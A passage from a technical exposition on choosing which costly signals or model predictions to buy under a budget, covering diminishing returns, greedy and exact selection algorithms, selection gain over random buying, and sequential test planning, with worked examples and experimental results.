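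Krause and Guestrin use an algorithm that restores the 63% guarantee for submodular gains. The buyer starts from every affordable set of three signals and extends each one by repeatedly adding the affordable signal with the highest gain per unit of cost. The buyer then keeps the best of these sets and the smaller affordable sets. The number of calculations grows with the fifth power of the number of signals. For a simpler algorithm it grows only with the square, but the guarantee is half as large, about 32%.

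The repair would also find Z1 and Z2 in the example above, because it checks every pair, but its guarantee doesn't cover gains that are not submodular.

### When information gain has diminishing returns

Information gain is submodular if the signals are independent once Y is known, as Krause and Guestrin prove. This is the assumption behind the naive Bayes classifier, and it means that the signals' errors have nothing to do with each other. In that case, a buyer who already has the signals Z_S and adds Z_j gains

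H(Z_j | Z_S) − H(Z_j | Y)

where H is entropy. The first term is how uncertain the buyer is about the new reading, and the second is how much of that uncertainty is noise. The noise term stays the same whatever the buyer already has, while the first term can only fall as the buyer learns more, so the gain can only fall.

A common shortcut is to buy whichever signal is hardest to predict from those already bought. This avoids overlap but ignores the noise term. It also tends to place temperature sensors around the edge of a building, because sensors that are far apart predict each other poorly. Part of each sensor's range then falls outside the building and is wasted.

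Z1 and Z2 break the independence condition because both contain N. The two coins in the previous section also break it. The outcome there was 1 if exactly one coin showed heads, so once the outcome is known, either coin determines the other.

Under the independence condition, greedy choice is about as good as any fast method for maximizing information gain. Krause and Guestrin show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e of the maximum unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Exact entropies can also be hard to compute, so their algorithm estimates them by sampling, which lowers the guarantee by an amount the buyer can make as small as desired.

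### Gains that add up and gains that reinforce each other

Suppose Y = V + W + e, where V, W and e are independent normal variables with variance 1, and V and W are for sale. Bingham uses this model to show that information gain is not submodular even for normal variables.

| Signals bought | Variance left | Total fall in variance | Total information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 0 |
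| V or W | 2 | 1 | 0.203 |
| V and W | 1 | 2 | 0.549 |

Each signal removes exactly one unit of variance, whether or not the buyer has the other. Likewise, in any sum of independent parts, buying one part removes that part's variance, whichever others the buyer has. A buyer who scores signals by squared error can therefore value each one separately without any loss.

For normal variables, information gain is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of the old variance to the new one. The first purchase cuts the variance by a third and the second cuts it by half, so the second provides more information (0.347 nats versus 0.203).

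For a given number of signals, the same set is best under both scores here, because the information gain is largest when the remaining variance is smallest. The scores can imply different stopping points. If each signal costs the equivalent of 0.25 nats, a buyer who looks one step ahead buys nothing, although the pair gains 0.549 nats for a cost of 0.50.

The payoffs of a decision can also make signals complements. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) gives an example with two equally likely classes and two independent readings, each right 75% of the time. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses 3, and declining to answer scores 0. After one reading, answering has an expected payoff of 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0, the same as declining, so one reading alone is worth nothing. When two readings agree, the answer they give is right 90% of the time and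 has an expected payoff of 0.6. They agree 62.5% of the time, so the pair is worth 0.625 × 0.6 = 0.375.

The same two readings have diminishing returns under squared error, with the class coded as 0 or 1. The first reduces the expected error by 0.0625 and the second reduces it by a further 0.0375. Whether signals are complements can therefore depend on the payoff as well as on the signals.

### Measuring the departure from diminishing returns

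Greedy selection often works well in practice even when its gains are not submodular. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, explain this with a number they call the submodularity ratio. They study linear regression, where F is R², the share of the outcome's variance that the chosen variables explain. The ratio is

γ = min [ Σ_{j in S} ( F(L ∪ {j}) − F(L) ) ] / [ F(L ∪ S) − F(L) ]

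Here L is any subset of the greedy buyer's set, including the empty set, and S is any group of up to k signals outside L. The numerator is the sum of the gains from adding each signal in S to L separately. The denominator is the gain from adding them all together. A low ratio means that some group of signals is worth much more than its members appear to be worth separately.

Das and Kempe prove that greedy selection achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best R². The proof is the same as above, except that the best next purchase closes at least γ/k of the gap instead of 1/k. F is submodular if and only if the ratio is at least 1 for every choice of starting set and k. At γ = 1, the bound is again 63%.

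In the three-signal example, the lowest ratio occurs after buying Z3. Adding Z1 alone would then remove 0.152 and adding Z2 alone would remove nothing, but adding both would remove the remaining 0.474. So γ is about 0.32, which guarantees greedy selection at least 27% of the best reduction; it achieves 68%. In the version with much noisier readings, γ is about 0.01, the guarantee is 1%, and greedy selection achieves 2%.

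Computing γ requires checking a very large number of groups. The smallest eigenvalue of the signals' correlation matrix is a lower bound that is quicker to compute. It is close to zero when some weighted combination of the signals barely varies. In the example it is 0.13, which guarantees only 12%. This bound is often too pessimistic, because two nearly identical signals also produce a tiny eigenvalue, even if they are merely redundant and don't harm greedy selection.

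Das and Kempe compared greedy selection with exhaustive search, choosing up to eight variables from each of three datasets. They used a house-price dataset with 15 variables, a life-expectancy dataset with 29 variables for 65 countries, and a synthetic dataset. Greedy selection was optimal or nearly optimal on all three. Ranking variables by their individual correlation with the outcome, which ignores overlap, did worst.

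The theory only partly explains these results. The submodularity ratio was usually below 0.4, and a ratio of 0.4 guarantees roughly a third of the best R². Ignoring groups that would add less than 20% to the current R² raised the ratios on the two real datasets to 0.8 or more. The experiments also used the same data to select and score variables, so they don't show how much worse greedy selection becomes when a buyer has to estimate the correlations from a small sample.

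### Problems with exact solutions

In some models, a buyer can find the best set exactly, even without submodularity. Krause and Guestrin do this for chains, in which each variable depends on the others only through its immediate neighbours. If hourly temperatures form a chain, a forecaster who knows the noon temperature learns nothing more about the afternoon from the morning readings. Buying the noon reading therefore splits the day into two separate problems.

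Their algorithm solves the shortest stretches of the chain first and combines them into longer ones. With n time points and a whole-number budget B, it needs about Bn³/6 evaluations of the expected reward at a single point. Choosing 12 hours out of 24 takes roughly 28,000 evaluations, although there are 2.7 million possible sets. The method handles unequal prices, and the reward can be based on squared error, entropy or a decision payoff. However, it assumes that each purchase reveals a variable in the chain without noise.

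On temperature records from an office building, the exact method lowered expected uncertainty by several percent more than greedy selection when the budget covered fewer than about half of the hours. With larger budgets, the two methods chose almost the same hours. A second test involved locating the boundaries of certain DNA regions by asking an expert about individual positions. With six questions, the exact method made 25% fewer classification errors than greedy selection.

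The problem is far harder in slightly more general models. Krause and Guestrin prove that finding the best set for a decision payoff is NP^PP-complete when two chains influence each other or when the network branches like a tree. Computer scientists believe that NP^PP-complete problems are much harder than NP-complete ones.

Even computing the value of a single set of signals can be intractable. When value is measured by decision payoffs in a naive Bayes model, computing it exactly is as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula, and no fast algorithm can approximate it to within any fixed factor unless P = NP. Information gain has diminishing returns in these same models, so what a buyer can compute depends heavily on the choice of score.

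These are worst-case results. The proof uses a very large payoff that the buyer receives only after an extremely rare combination of readings. When payoffs are moderate, a buyer can estimate a set's value by simulation to within a small absolute error, and that may be accurate enough for the decision.

### Searching through sets

Bilgic and Getoor (2014), in *Value of Information Lattice*, reduce the search by considering only sets in which every signal could still affect the prediction given the others. If a chest X-ray makes a skin test for tuberculosis redundant, for example, no set needs to contain both. Their method, VOILA, identifies such redundancies from a Bayesian network, a diagram of the direct dependencies between variables.

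| Medical dataset | Signals | All sets | Sets left to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disorders | 5 | 32 | 26 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 256 | 139 |
| Heart disease | 13 | 8,192 | 990 |
| Hepatitis | 19 | 524,288 | 18,132 |
| Thyroid disease | 20 | 1,048,576 | 28,806 |

The method also avoids some computation because a set of signals is worth at least as much as any of its subsets. If a large set and a small set inside it have the same value, every set in between has that value too, so the buyer doesn't need to compute it.

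How many sets VOILA can discard depends on the network. In a naive Bayes model, no signal makes another completely redundant, so VOILA can't discard any sets, and in the worst case the search still grows exponentially. The reductions in the table also depend on networks learned from data, and if a network wrongly leaves out a dependence, the search may discard a useful set.

In Bilgic and Getoor's illustrative problem, a wrong classification costs 50. One test alone lowers the expected cost by 1.2 and the other alone doesn't lower it at all, but the two together lower it by 5.4. If each test cost 2, a greedy buyer would order neither, although buying both would save a net 1.4. Bilgic and Getoor report that this is why greedy selection tended not to buy tests on their medical datasets.

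Many signals are also bought together, which is another reason to value them as a set. Doctors usually order several blood tests at once, and only the first test's price includes drawing the blood, so the set can cost less than the tests would separately.

Companies that buy data about potential customers face the same problem, with a different price for each attribute. *Cost-Restricted Feature Selection for Data Acquisition* develops an algorithm to minimise the prediction error of a linear or logistic regression within a budget. For linear regression, the problem is NP-hard even when all prices are equal, so no fast exact method is likely to work in every case.

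### More of the same signal

Sometimes the buyer chooses how many copies of one signal to buy, such as repeated measurements or opinions from similar experts. Bikhchandani and Mamer (2013), in *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss*, study when each additional copy is worth less than the one before, assuming squared error and copies that are independent given Y.

Returns diminish in several standard models where the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the data. These include normal measurements of a normal quantity and yes-or-no observations used to estimate an unknown proportion with a beta prior. In these models, n copies leave an error of

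Var(Y) × n0 / (n0 + n)

where n0 is the strength of the prior, expressed as a number of copies. With n0 = 1 and Var(Y) = 1, the error falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.333 and 0.25, so the first three copies gain 0.5, 0.167 and 0.083. If each copy costs 0.1, the buyer should take two. Diminishing returns guarantee that the buyer can stop there without checking larger numbers.

Krause and Guestrin found that the returns from extra readings fell quickly in a building where three light sensors guided the lighting and could each take up to ten readings a day. One reading per sensor gave nearly the same combined benefit in comfort and energy savings as all ten.

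Returns to further tests can rise at first when the outcome is rare. Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients and a test is right 95% of the time, with independent errors when the doctor repeats it. One positive result raises the probability of disease to only 16%, but two raise it to 78%. Before any test, the variance of the outcome is 0.0099. The first test is expected to reduce it by 0.0014, or 14%, and the second by another 0.0056, for a total reduction of 71%.

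Bikhchandani and Mamer find the same pattern for tests that are right 75% or 85% of the time, but not for one that is right 99% of the time, because a single result from that test is convincing enough. The expected information gains from the 95% test do fall, from 0.026 nats to 0.019, as they must when the errors are independent. This is the reverse of the example with V and W, where squared-error gains were constant and information gains rose. Diminishing returns under one score therefore don't imply diminishing returns under the other.

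Rising returns also make it harder to divide a budget among several projects. If returns diminish in every project and the projects are independent, the buyer can keep choosing the signal that adds the most value per unit of cost. If returns rise at first, a buyer following this rule may never start on a project that would repay a larger investment.

### When a little information is worth almost nothing

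Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information is worth almost nothing, so marginal returns must increase before they can diminish.

Improving a test's accuracy can bring increasing returns. Suppose Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the test is right with probability ½ + d. The result moves the posterior mean to ½ + d or ½ − d, so the test reduces expected squared error by d². At 51% accuracy, the reduction is 0.0001, out of an initial variance of 0.25. At 60% accuracy, the advantage over guessing is ten times as large, and the reduction is 0.01, a hundred times as large.

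If the price is proportional to d, the best choice is always either a perfect test or no test, never a moderately accurate one. At a price of 0.3d, a test with d = 0.1 costs 0.03 and removes only 0.01, while a perfect test costs 0.15 and removes 0.25. A buyer who tried only a small purchase would therefore wrongly conclude that the information is not worth its price.

The result depends on how the buyer measures the amount of information. Suppose Y is normal with variance 1 and the signal has precision k, meaning that its noise has variance 1/k. The signal then reduces the variance of Y by k/(1 + k). This is close to k when k is small, and returns diminish from the start. Whether a small purchase is worthwhile depends on whether the seller charges by accuracy, precision or something else.

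It also depends on the decision. A weak test was worth nothing to the manager in the first example, but for a bank that is exactly indifferent between making a loan and refusing it, even a weak signal has value, in proportion to how far it moves the probability.

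## When the choice should differ from case to case

The best set of signals for the average case may not be the best for every case. The free signals arrive first, so they can be used to choose which others to buy in each case. In one widely used family of models, choosing this way gains nothing, and in real data the gain can be much smaller than it first appears.

### Why one set is enough for normal variables

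Suppose the outcome and all the signals are jointly normal (Gaussian), with known means and covariances. Let W contain the cheap signals and a bought set S, let L be the best linear forecast of Y from W, and let D = Y − L be its error. D is uncorrelated with every signal in W, because otherwise different weights would improve the forecast. Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so D has the same spread whatever values the signals take. L is therefore the posterior mean, and the error that S leaves is

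Q(S, x) = Var(D) = Σ_YY − Σ_YW Σ_WW⁻¹ Σ_WY

where each Σ is a block of the covariance matrix. The values of the cheap signals do not appear on the right-hand side, so the affordable set with the lowest error for one case has the lowest error for every case. For example, if Y has mean zero and variance 1 and a reading adds noise of variance 1, a reading of 0.1 moves the forecast to 0.05 and a reading of 4 moves it to 2, but both leave an error of 0.5.

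Waiting for one result before choosing the next signal doesn't help either. A rule that reacts to results buys different sets of signals in different cases, and its average error is an average of the errors those sets leave. Always buying the set that leaves the smallest error does at least as well, provided it fits the budget. Wasilkowski and Wozniakowski (1984), in *Can Adaption Help on the Average?*, prove this for a broad class of linear problems, including estimating the integral of an unknown function from its values at n points. Choosing the points in advance can also save time, because n processors can compute all n values at once, while a rule that reacts to results has to wait for each one.

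When the budget limits average spending, the buyer can spend more on some cases than on others. *Information of varying cardinality* (Wasilkowski, 1986) shows that varying the number of observations can beat a fixed number, even for Gaussian problems. But when the error depends only on which set of signals is bought, the average error depends only on how often the buyer uses each set, so a coin toss can divide the cases as well as any cheap signal.

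The result also depends on knowing the covariances. *Info-Greedy sequential adaptive compressed sensing* (2014) points out that adapting to earlier readings helps when the assumed covariances are inaccurate, because each reading can correct them. In *Nonmyopic Active Learning of Gaussian Processes*, Krause and Guestrin bound how much choosing measurement locations sequentially can improve on fixing them in advance.

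The result can also fail for payoffs other than squared error. Suppose acting yields Y − t, and a signal gives the posterior mean a standard deviation of 1. The signal is worth 0.40 if the forecast without it equals t, but only 0.008 if that forecast is 2 below t. The signal reduces variance by the same amount in both cases, so the cheap signals help here by showing which decisions are close.

### Interactions and uneven noise

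To see when squared error does favour different purchases, write the outcome as

Y = f(x) + a(x)Z + e

where Z has mean zero and variance 1 and is independent of x, and e is noise that no purchase can remove. Buying Z lowers the error by a(x)². The benefit varies between cases only if a(x)² does, which requires an interaction: the cheap signals must change how strongly Z affects the outcome. The two-group example worked this way. The term f(x) drops out, so a cheap signal can predict most of the outcome and still say nothing about where to buy.

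Measurement quality can also vary. If the buyer sees Z plus noise of variance v(x), the benefit is a(x)² / (1 + v(x)). With a(x) = 2, a clear scan with noise variance 0.25 lowers the error by 3.2, and a blurred one with noise variance 3 lowers it by 1. If half the patients will have clear scans, and the hospital can tell which from their size or age, scanning those patients lowers the average error by 1.6, compared with 1.05 for scanning a random half.

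Noise in e makes forecasts less accurate without making Z more useful. Suppose the forecast error without the signal is 10 in one group and 4 in another, and buying the signal reduces it by 1 in the first and 3 in the second. A buyer who spends where the forecast is least certain will choose the first group and reduce the error by 1 instead of 3.

When the outcome is yes or no, a signal's value usually varies from case to case without any special construction. A test that is right 80% of the time lowers the expected squared error by 0.09 for a patient whose chance of disease is 50%, but by only about 0.0002 for a patient whose chance is 1%. The Gaussian result is therefore a poor guide to diagnosis, where cheap signals such as age can change the starting probability a lot.

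### The gain over random buying

Let Δ be the reward with a signal minus the reward without it, for the same case. Let τ(x) be the average of Δ among cases with cheap signals x, and let s(x) be the probability that the rule buys. If the rule buys in a share b of cases, buying at random at the same rate would earn b times the average benefit. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAISE*, call the extra reward over random buying the selection gain:

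G = E( s(X)Δ ) − b E(Δ) = Cov( s(X), τ(X) )

The last step holds because s depends only on x, so we can average Δ within each x first. If the signal has the same price in every case, the price cancels because both rules buy the signal equally often.

In the earlier example, the benefit was 8 in half of all cases and 2 in the others. Targeted buying earned 4 per case and random buying earned 2.5, so the selection gain was 1.5. If the benefits were 3 and −3, the signal would be worthless on average, but the selection gain would still be 1.5. If the benefit were 5 in every case, the selection gain would be zero for every rule.

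The covariance form also implies that G, the gain from targeting, is at most √(b(1 − b)) times the standard deviation of τ(X), which is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 in the example. This limit is highest when the rule buys the signal in half of all cases and falls to zero when it buys the signal in all of them.

Medical statisticians use the same quantity to judge rules for deciding whom to treat. Li and Imai (2024), in *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning*, call it the population average prescriptive effect and show how to estimate it without bias from a randomised trial, whatever algorithm produced the rule. If the analyst has to estimate the cut-off from the same data to meet a budget, the estimate can be slightly biased. *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules* (2019) bounds this bias.

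Li and Imai warn against using selection gain to compare rules that treat very different shares of people. In the example, a rule that buys in all the low-benefit cases and 80% of the high-benefit ones lowers the average error by 4.2. Random buying at the same 90% rate would lower it by 4.5, so the selection gain is −0.3. A rule that buys in 10% of cases, all of them high-benefit, has a selection gain of +0.3 but lowers the average error by only 0.8.

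A positive selection gain doesn't guarantee that buying is worth the price. Write μ for the average benefit and V = bμ + G for what the rule earns before paying. At a price of λ per purchase, the rule beats both buying everywhere and buying nowhere if

(μ − V) / (1 − b) < λ < V / b

For the rule that buys in the high-benefit half, this gives the same range of prices as before, 2 to 8.

### Gains that come from noise

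An analyst can't observe the true benefit τ(x) directly, only a measured benefit for each case that is partly luck. Ranking cases by measured benefit therefore favors the lucky ones. If the analyst then uses the same measurements to evaluate the choice, the estimated value includes that luck.

Suppose the true benefit is zero in every case and the measured benefits are normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The 30% of cases with the highest measurements average 1.16, so choosing them appears to have a selection gain of 0.3 × 1.16 = 0.35. New measurements of the same cases would average zero. A larger sample doesn't fix this, because the noise in its top 30% would also average about 1.16.

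The same problem arises when an analyst picks the best of several AI models for each question. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) trained five copies of one model that differed only in their random seed, and had each copy answer 240 geometry problems 16 times. They counted a problem as covered if a copy was right at least 10% of the time. Picking the copy that scored best on each problem appeared to cover 11.3 percentage points more problems than the best single copy. When they shuffled the 80 answers to each problem among the five copies, which removes any real difference between them, the apparent advantage was still 9.6 points on average. When they chose copies using half of the answers and scored them on the other half, the advantage was 2 points. Their tests could have missed a modest real advantage.

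Part of the apparent gain from choosing case by case can be real when the options differ more. *VidRouteBench* (Wang, 2026) compared 16 ways of generating video from text, with prices that varied by a factor of 121. On a subset of prompts, choosing the best option for each prompt on one random run and scoring it on another kept 47% of the apparent gain. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found that much of the apparent gain from choosing among nine language models remained with ten answers per question instead of one.

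A buyer may be unable to exploit even a real advantage, because they must choose before seeing the answers. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) therefore distinguishes the gain available in hindsight, the gain available with a given signal, and the gain a trained rule achieves. If a trained rule fails, a better rule or a better cheap signal might still succeed. In Wang's data, a rule that used the text of the prompt raised quality by 0.188 over the best mixture of options that ignored the prompt, compared with 0.010 when the training labels were shuffled. The same analysis of twelve commercial models, each with a single setting, found almost nothing to predict. Wang attributes the difference to the cheap settings in the first pool, which reduce quality much less on some prompts than on others.

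Splitting the data removes this bias only if the held-out rewards are trustworthy. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, study evaluations that use a model to estimate what would have happened under the choice not made. They simulated refugee placement so that no rule could beat random assignment, and a standard evaluation still reported employment gains of about 60%. Using separate models for choosing and scoring doesn't solve this, because both can have the same systematic errors. A buyer can avoid relying on such estimates by buying the signal for every case in a test sample and recording the reward both with and without it.

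### The RAISE experiments

Yuan and colleagues did this for a signal that requires one call to a large language model per user. The model reads a user's history of news articles or products and suggests three things the user may be looking for, which a recommender then uses to rank new items. The reward is NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant items appear near the top of the first ten. They call it acquisition collapse when a signal helps on average, or appears to help in hindsight, but choosing when to acquire it has not been shown to improve results on held-out data.

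They began with synthetic data in which they knew the true benefits. Each of 4,000 users had eight free features, and the rule could buy the signal for 30% of users. In one version, every user had the same benefit of 0.1. In a second, the benefit varied with the features, with an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A third had the same variation around an average of zero. In each version they also shuffled the features among users, which kept the benefits unchanged but made them impossible to predict.

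When the benefit varied with the features, the selection gain was 0.106 higher with the true features than with the shuffled ones (95% interval 0.102 to 0.109). This difference was the same for both averages, as the covariance formula implies. Perfect targeting would gain 0.3 × 0.348, or about 0.104, so the trained rule captured nearly all of the possible gain. When the benefit was constant, the difference was −0.001, and its interval included zero.

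The synthetic test also exposed a flaw in a natural screening rule, which approves selective buying only if the signal helps on average and its benefit is predictable. The rule withheld approval in 19 of 20 repetitions of the zero-average version, even though selective buying worked as well there as in the approved version. More data would not fix this, because the signal's true average benefit is zero.

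On the original recommendation data, the apparent gains disappeared when scored on independent rewards. Among 1,263 readers in MIND, a Microsoft news dataset, choosing the users with the highest measured benefits appeared to gain 0.052 even after Yuan and colleagues shuffled the rewards. A cluster of users chosen for its high rewards showed a gain of 0.0097 when scored on those same rewards and −0.0002 when scored on independent ones. Tests also found no predictable benefit among these readers or among 650 Amazon customers.

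These samples may have been too small. When Yuan and colleagues added artificial differences between clusters of users, their method detected them only once they reached 0.20 times the variation within clusters for MIND and 0.35 times for Amazon. The ratios in the real data were only 0.08 and 0.06. The benefit may have been either unpredictable or too weakly predictable to detect.

The result was different in a new group of 4,954 MIND readers. Yuan and colleagues tried four kinds of selection rule with each of two recommenders, GRU and SASRec, and scored each rule on users it had not been trained on. For six of the eight combinations, the 95% interval for the selection gain was entirely above zero, without adjustment for the number of comparisons. A simple linear rule had a selection gain of 0.0071 with GRU (interval 0.0046 to 0.0095) and 0.0052 with SASRec (0.0024 to 0.0079). Choosing and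 scoring on the same rewards would have produced estimates of 0.043 and 0.056, about 6 and 11 times as large.

With GRU, calling the language model for 30% of readers kept about 72% of the benefit of calling it for everyone. Selective calling is therefore the best of the three policies if a call costs between about 0.007 and 0.041 in units of NDCG@10. A gain may have appeared this time because the sample was larger, but the users and the reward calculation had also changed. When Yuan and colleagues increased only the number of training users, from 500 to 3,354, the gain did not clearly grow.

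Finally, they ran a pilot in which they fixed every decision before scoring the outcomes. They used new MIND readers and new Amazon customers. Each group had 800 users for an initial audit, 1,600 for training the rule and 1,600 for evaluation. The rule chose 480 of the evaluation users. The main test was MIND with GRU, and they had set 0.005 in advance as the smallest selection gain that would be useful in practice.

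| Users and recommender | Decision from the audit | Selection gain | 95% interval | Above 0.005? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIND, GRU | Insufficient evidence | 0.0054 | 0.0013 to 0.0097 | Unresolved |
| MIND, SASRec | Insufficient evidence | 0.0050 | 0.0002 to 0.0099 | Unresolved |
| Amazon, GRU | Approve | 0.0159 | 0.0076 to 0.0244 | Yes |
| Amazon, SASRec | Approve | 0.0172 | 0.0094 to 0.0253 | Yes |

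Selective buying beat random buying in all four settings, and the audit approved it in the two where the gain was clearly large enough. A test of the average benefit alone, or a rule that approves everything, would also have approved both Amazon settings, so this doesn't show that the audit is better than simpler checks. No setting was clearly below the target, so the pilot could not test whether the audit would reject a bad one. The two recommenders also had the same users, and the pilot used historical records instead of live recommendations.

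### One set of AI models or a set for each input

When several signals are for sale, a rule can choose a different set for each case. Xu and colleagues compare two methods for buying predictions from pretrained AI models. ACES-T queries the same models for every input, while ACES-I can query different models for different inputs.

ACES-T uses a search called branch and bound to find the set of models within budget that has the lowest training error. This works because adding a model to a least-squares fit can never raise its training error. Suppose the best set found so far has an error of 0.35, and a fit using models 2, 3 and 4 has an error of 0.40. No subset of those three can have an error below 0.40, so the search discards all eight subsets after one fit. It also discards groups that contain no set within budget. The result is the same as trying every set within budget, but usually with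 far fewer fits.

ACES-I learns when to query another model and when to stop by working backwards from the full set of models. It learns a rule for each of many values of the budget multiplier, keeps the rules whose average cost on separate validation data is within the budget, and picks the one with the lowest error on that data. True spending can still exceed the budget. In the simulation described below, with 300 validation cases and a budget of 0.125, the paper's formula guarantees only that the average cost is below about 0.17 with 97.5% probability. The actual average was 0.104.

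As an earlier section explained, varying the set is strictly better in theory when two kinds of input have different best sets after counting the price. The theorem also gives a minimum improvement. Each of the two inputs has a region around it where its best set wins by some margin. The improvement is at least the smaller of the two regions' values for margin times probability. This assumes, among other things, that average spending changes smoothly with the multiplier. The same minimum applies when the alternative is a random choice between fixed sets with the same average cost, even if some of those sets cost more than the budget. The advantage therefore comes from matching sets to inputs, as selection gain does. With jointly normal variables and a correct linear forecast, every input has the same best set, so the theorem's condition isn't met.

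A budget can also slow learning. If one affordable set contains everything useful, the extra error from learning which set to buy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training cases. If every model carries some information and the buyer can't afford them all, the worst-case extra error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. Halving the extra error then takes four times as much data instead of twice as much.

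The slowdown comes from choosing between signals that are nearly equally good. Suppose there are two independent signals with variance 1, and the buyer can afford only one. If their coefficients are 0.05 and 0, buying the wrong one raises the error by 0.05² = 0.0025. If the coefficients are 0.25 and 0.20, the difference is just as hard to detect, but the wrong choice raises the error by 0.25² − 0.20² = 0.0225, nine times as much. A buyer without a budget could avoid the choice by averaging the forecasts from both. Xu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method within the budget avoids the slower rate, even if it varies the set. When one set is clearly better than its rivals, the faster rate returns.

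In their simulation where the same set of models suits every input, three inexpensive models have large errors that cancel when combined. With 300 training cases, ACES-T queried these three and had a mean-squared error of 0.275 at a cost of 0.075. Querying all five models gave an error of 0.274 but cost 0.295. Methods limited to a single model, or to correcting and averaging at most two, had errors between 0.56 and 0.67 and cost more than ACES-T. ACES-I did slightly worse than ACES-T and cost 0.097, partly because it sometimes queried an expensive model it didn't need.

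In the other simulation, where ACES-I reduced the error from 0.524 to 0.327, a free feature determines which three inexpensive models are useful. ACES-I queried each of the useful three on about 97% of inputs and each of the other three on 30% to 39%. Under the simulation's formulas, choosing randomly between fixed sets of models at the same average cost would give an error of at least about 0.45, so most of the improvement came from using the free feature and the models' answers.

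Xu and colleagues also predicted the prices of 4,614 laptops listed on Amazon, using six model configurations that cost from $0.005 to $4.93 per 10,000 predictions. Each listing had free features computed from its specifications, text and image. The errors below are root-mean-squared errors in the logarithm of the price, averaged over 20 random splits of the data. An error of 0.34 means being off by a factor of about 1.4.

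| Budget per 10,000 predictions | Error, ACES-T | Actual cost, ACES-T | Error, ACES-I | Actual cost, ACES-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.334 | 0.355 | $0.345 | 0.360 | $0.333 |
| $4.08 | 0.347 | $2.57 | 0.340 | $3.30 |
| $4.93 | 0.326 | $5.00 | 0.337 | $3.88 |
| $6.64 | 0.324 | $6.24 | 0.324 | $5.97 |

Buying nothing gave an error of 0.416, and querying all six models gave 0.318 at a cost of $11.60. The budgets use estimated prices, so actual costs can be slightly higher. ACES-I was more accurate than ACES-T at a budget of $4.08, just below the price of the strongest model, a version of Gemini that sees the whole listing. That budget was too small for ACES-T to query this model for every laptop, while ACES-I queried it for about 40% of them. Once the budget covered the model for every listing, ACES-T was more accurate.

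At $4.08, ACES-T had to keep every listing within the budget, while ACES-I only had to meet it on average, so ACES-I's advantage is not evidence of a selection gain. If 63% of listings were sent at random to the strongest model and the rest to the two cheapest, the errors in the table imply a cost of about $3.30 and an error of about 0.337, slightly lower than ACES-I's. In this application, being able to spend unevenly explains the whole improvement, and choosing which laptops to spend more on added nothing measurable.

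## Buying signals one at a time

A doctor can read one result before choosing the next test, and can stop once the answer is clear enough. Each result becomes known information, like the patient's age and sex at intake, and can change which of the remaining tests is worth its price. Waiting for results also makes planning harder, because a test may be worth buying mainly to help choose the next one.

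### The backward recursion

Let s stand for everything the buyer has seen so far: the cheap signals, the signals already bought and their values. If the buyer stops here, the forecast is m(s) and the expected squared error is

r(s) = E( (Y − m(s))² | s )

Here r(s) is the conditional error Q(∅, x) from before, with s in place of x. The substitution works because the next purchase depends only on s, just as purchases under the earlier rules depended only on x. The expected error after one more signal is Q({j}, s) = E( r(s, Zj) | s ). The expected reward of a sequential rule is minus the average of r(s) at the points where the rule stops.

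To find the best rule, let J(s) be the lowest expected total of final error and further spending, starting from s. Then

J(s) = min{ r(s), min_j [ λcj + E( J(s, Zj) | s ) ] }

The inner minimum is over the signals the buyer has not bought and can still afford. The buyer computes J backwards, starting from the states with nothing left to buy or no money left, where J(s) = r(s). Those values give J for the states one purchase earlier, and so on back to the start. λ is zero if there is a spending limit on each case and no other charge for spending, and it is the budget multiplier if the budget is an average.

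### A signal that identifies the useful one

Suppose Z1 and Z2 are independent and each equally likely to be +1 or −1, so each has variance 1. A third signal, Z0, is a fair coin that determines whether Y equals Z1 or Z2. The buyer can afford two of the three signals.

Buying Z0 alone leaves the error at 1, because you learn which signal matters but not its value. Z1 has an even chance of being the signal that matters, so if you buy only Z1, the best forecast is Z1/2 and the error falls to 0.75.

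| First purchase | Error after one signal | Best second purchase | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z0 | 1 | Whichever of Z1 and Z2 equals Y | 0 |
| Z1 | 0.75 | Z0 or Z2 | 0.5 |
| Z2 | 0.75 | Z0 or Z1 | 0.5 |

A greedy buyer takes Z1 (or Z2) first and ends with an error of 0.5. A buyer who works backwards buys Z0 first, because one more purchase then removes all the error. No fixed pair of signals gets the error below 0.5, so the whole improvement comes from choosing the second signal based on the first result. If Z1 and Z2 were normally distributed, the greedy buyer could use the size of Z1 to choose between Z0 and Z2, and would end with an error of about 0.38.

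When signals have prices instead of a budget limiting the purchases, the greedy buyer may buy nothing, as with the two coins earlier. If each signal costs 0.3 in units of squared error, the greedy buyer buys none, because no single signal reduces the error by more than 0.25 at the start. Buying Z0 and then the right signal would remove an error of 1 for a total of 0.6.

The advantage of waiting grows with the number of candidates. If Z0 picks out one of 20 signals, a buyer who has to fix the set in advance needs all 21 for an exact forecast, while a sequential buyer needs two. Aronsson and Chehreghani call this pattern delayed feature value. They note that short-sighted buying may be optimal when no signal has delayed value, but in other problems can be arbitrarily worse than planning ahead.

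### Why exact planning becomes infeasible

The recursion must compute a value for every state the buyer might reach. With K yes-or-no signals, each one is unbought, positive or negative, so there are 3^K states: 59,049 for ten signals and about 3.5 billion for twenty. With ten possible readings per signal instead of two, ten signals produce about 26 billion states, and with continuous readings there are infinitely many.

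The buyer also needs the probability of each next reading from each state, and usually has to estimate it. Aronsson and colleagues stress that planning is intractable in general even when all these probabilities are known. They cite a proof by Krause and Guestrin, who also give an exact method for chains, one of the few tractable cases.

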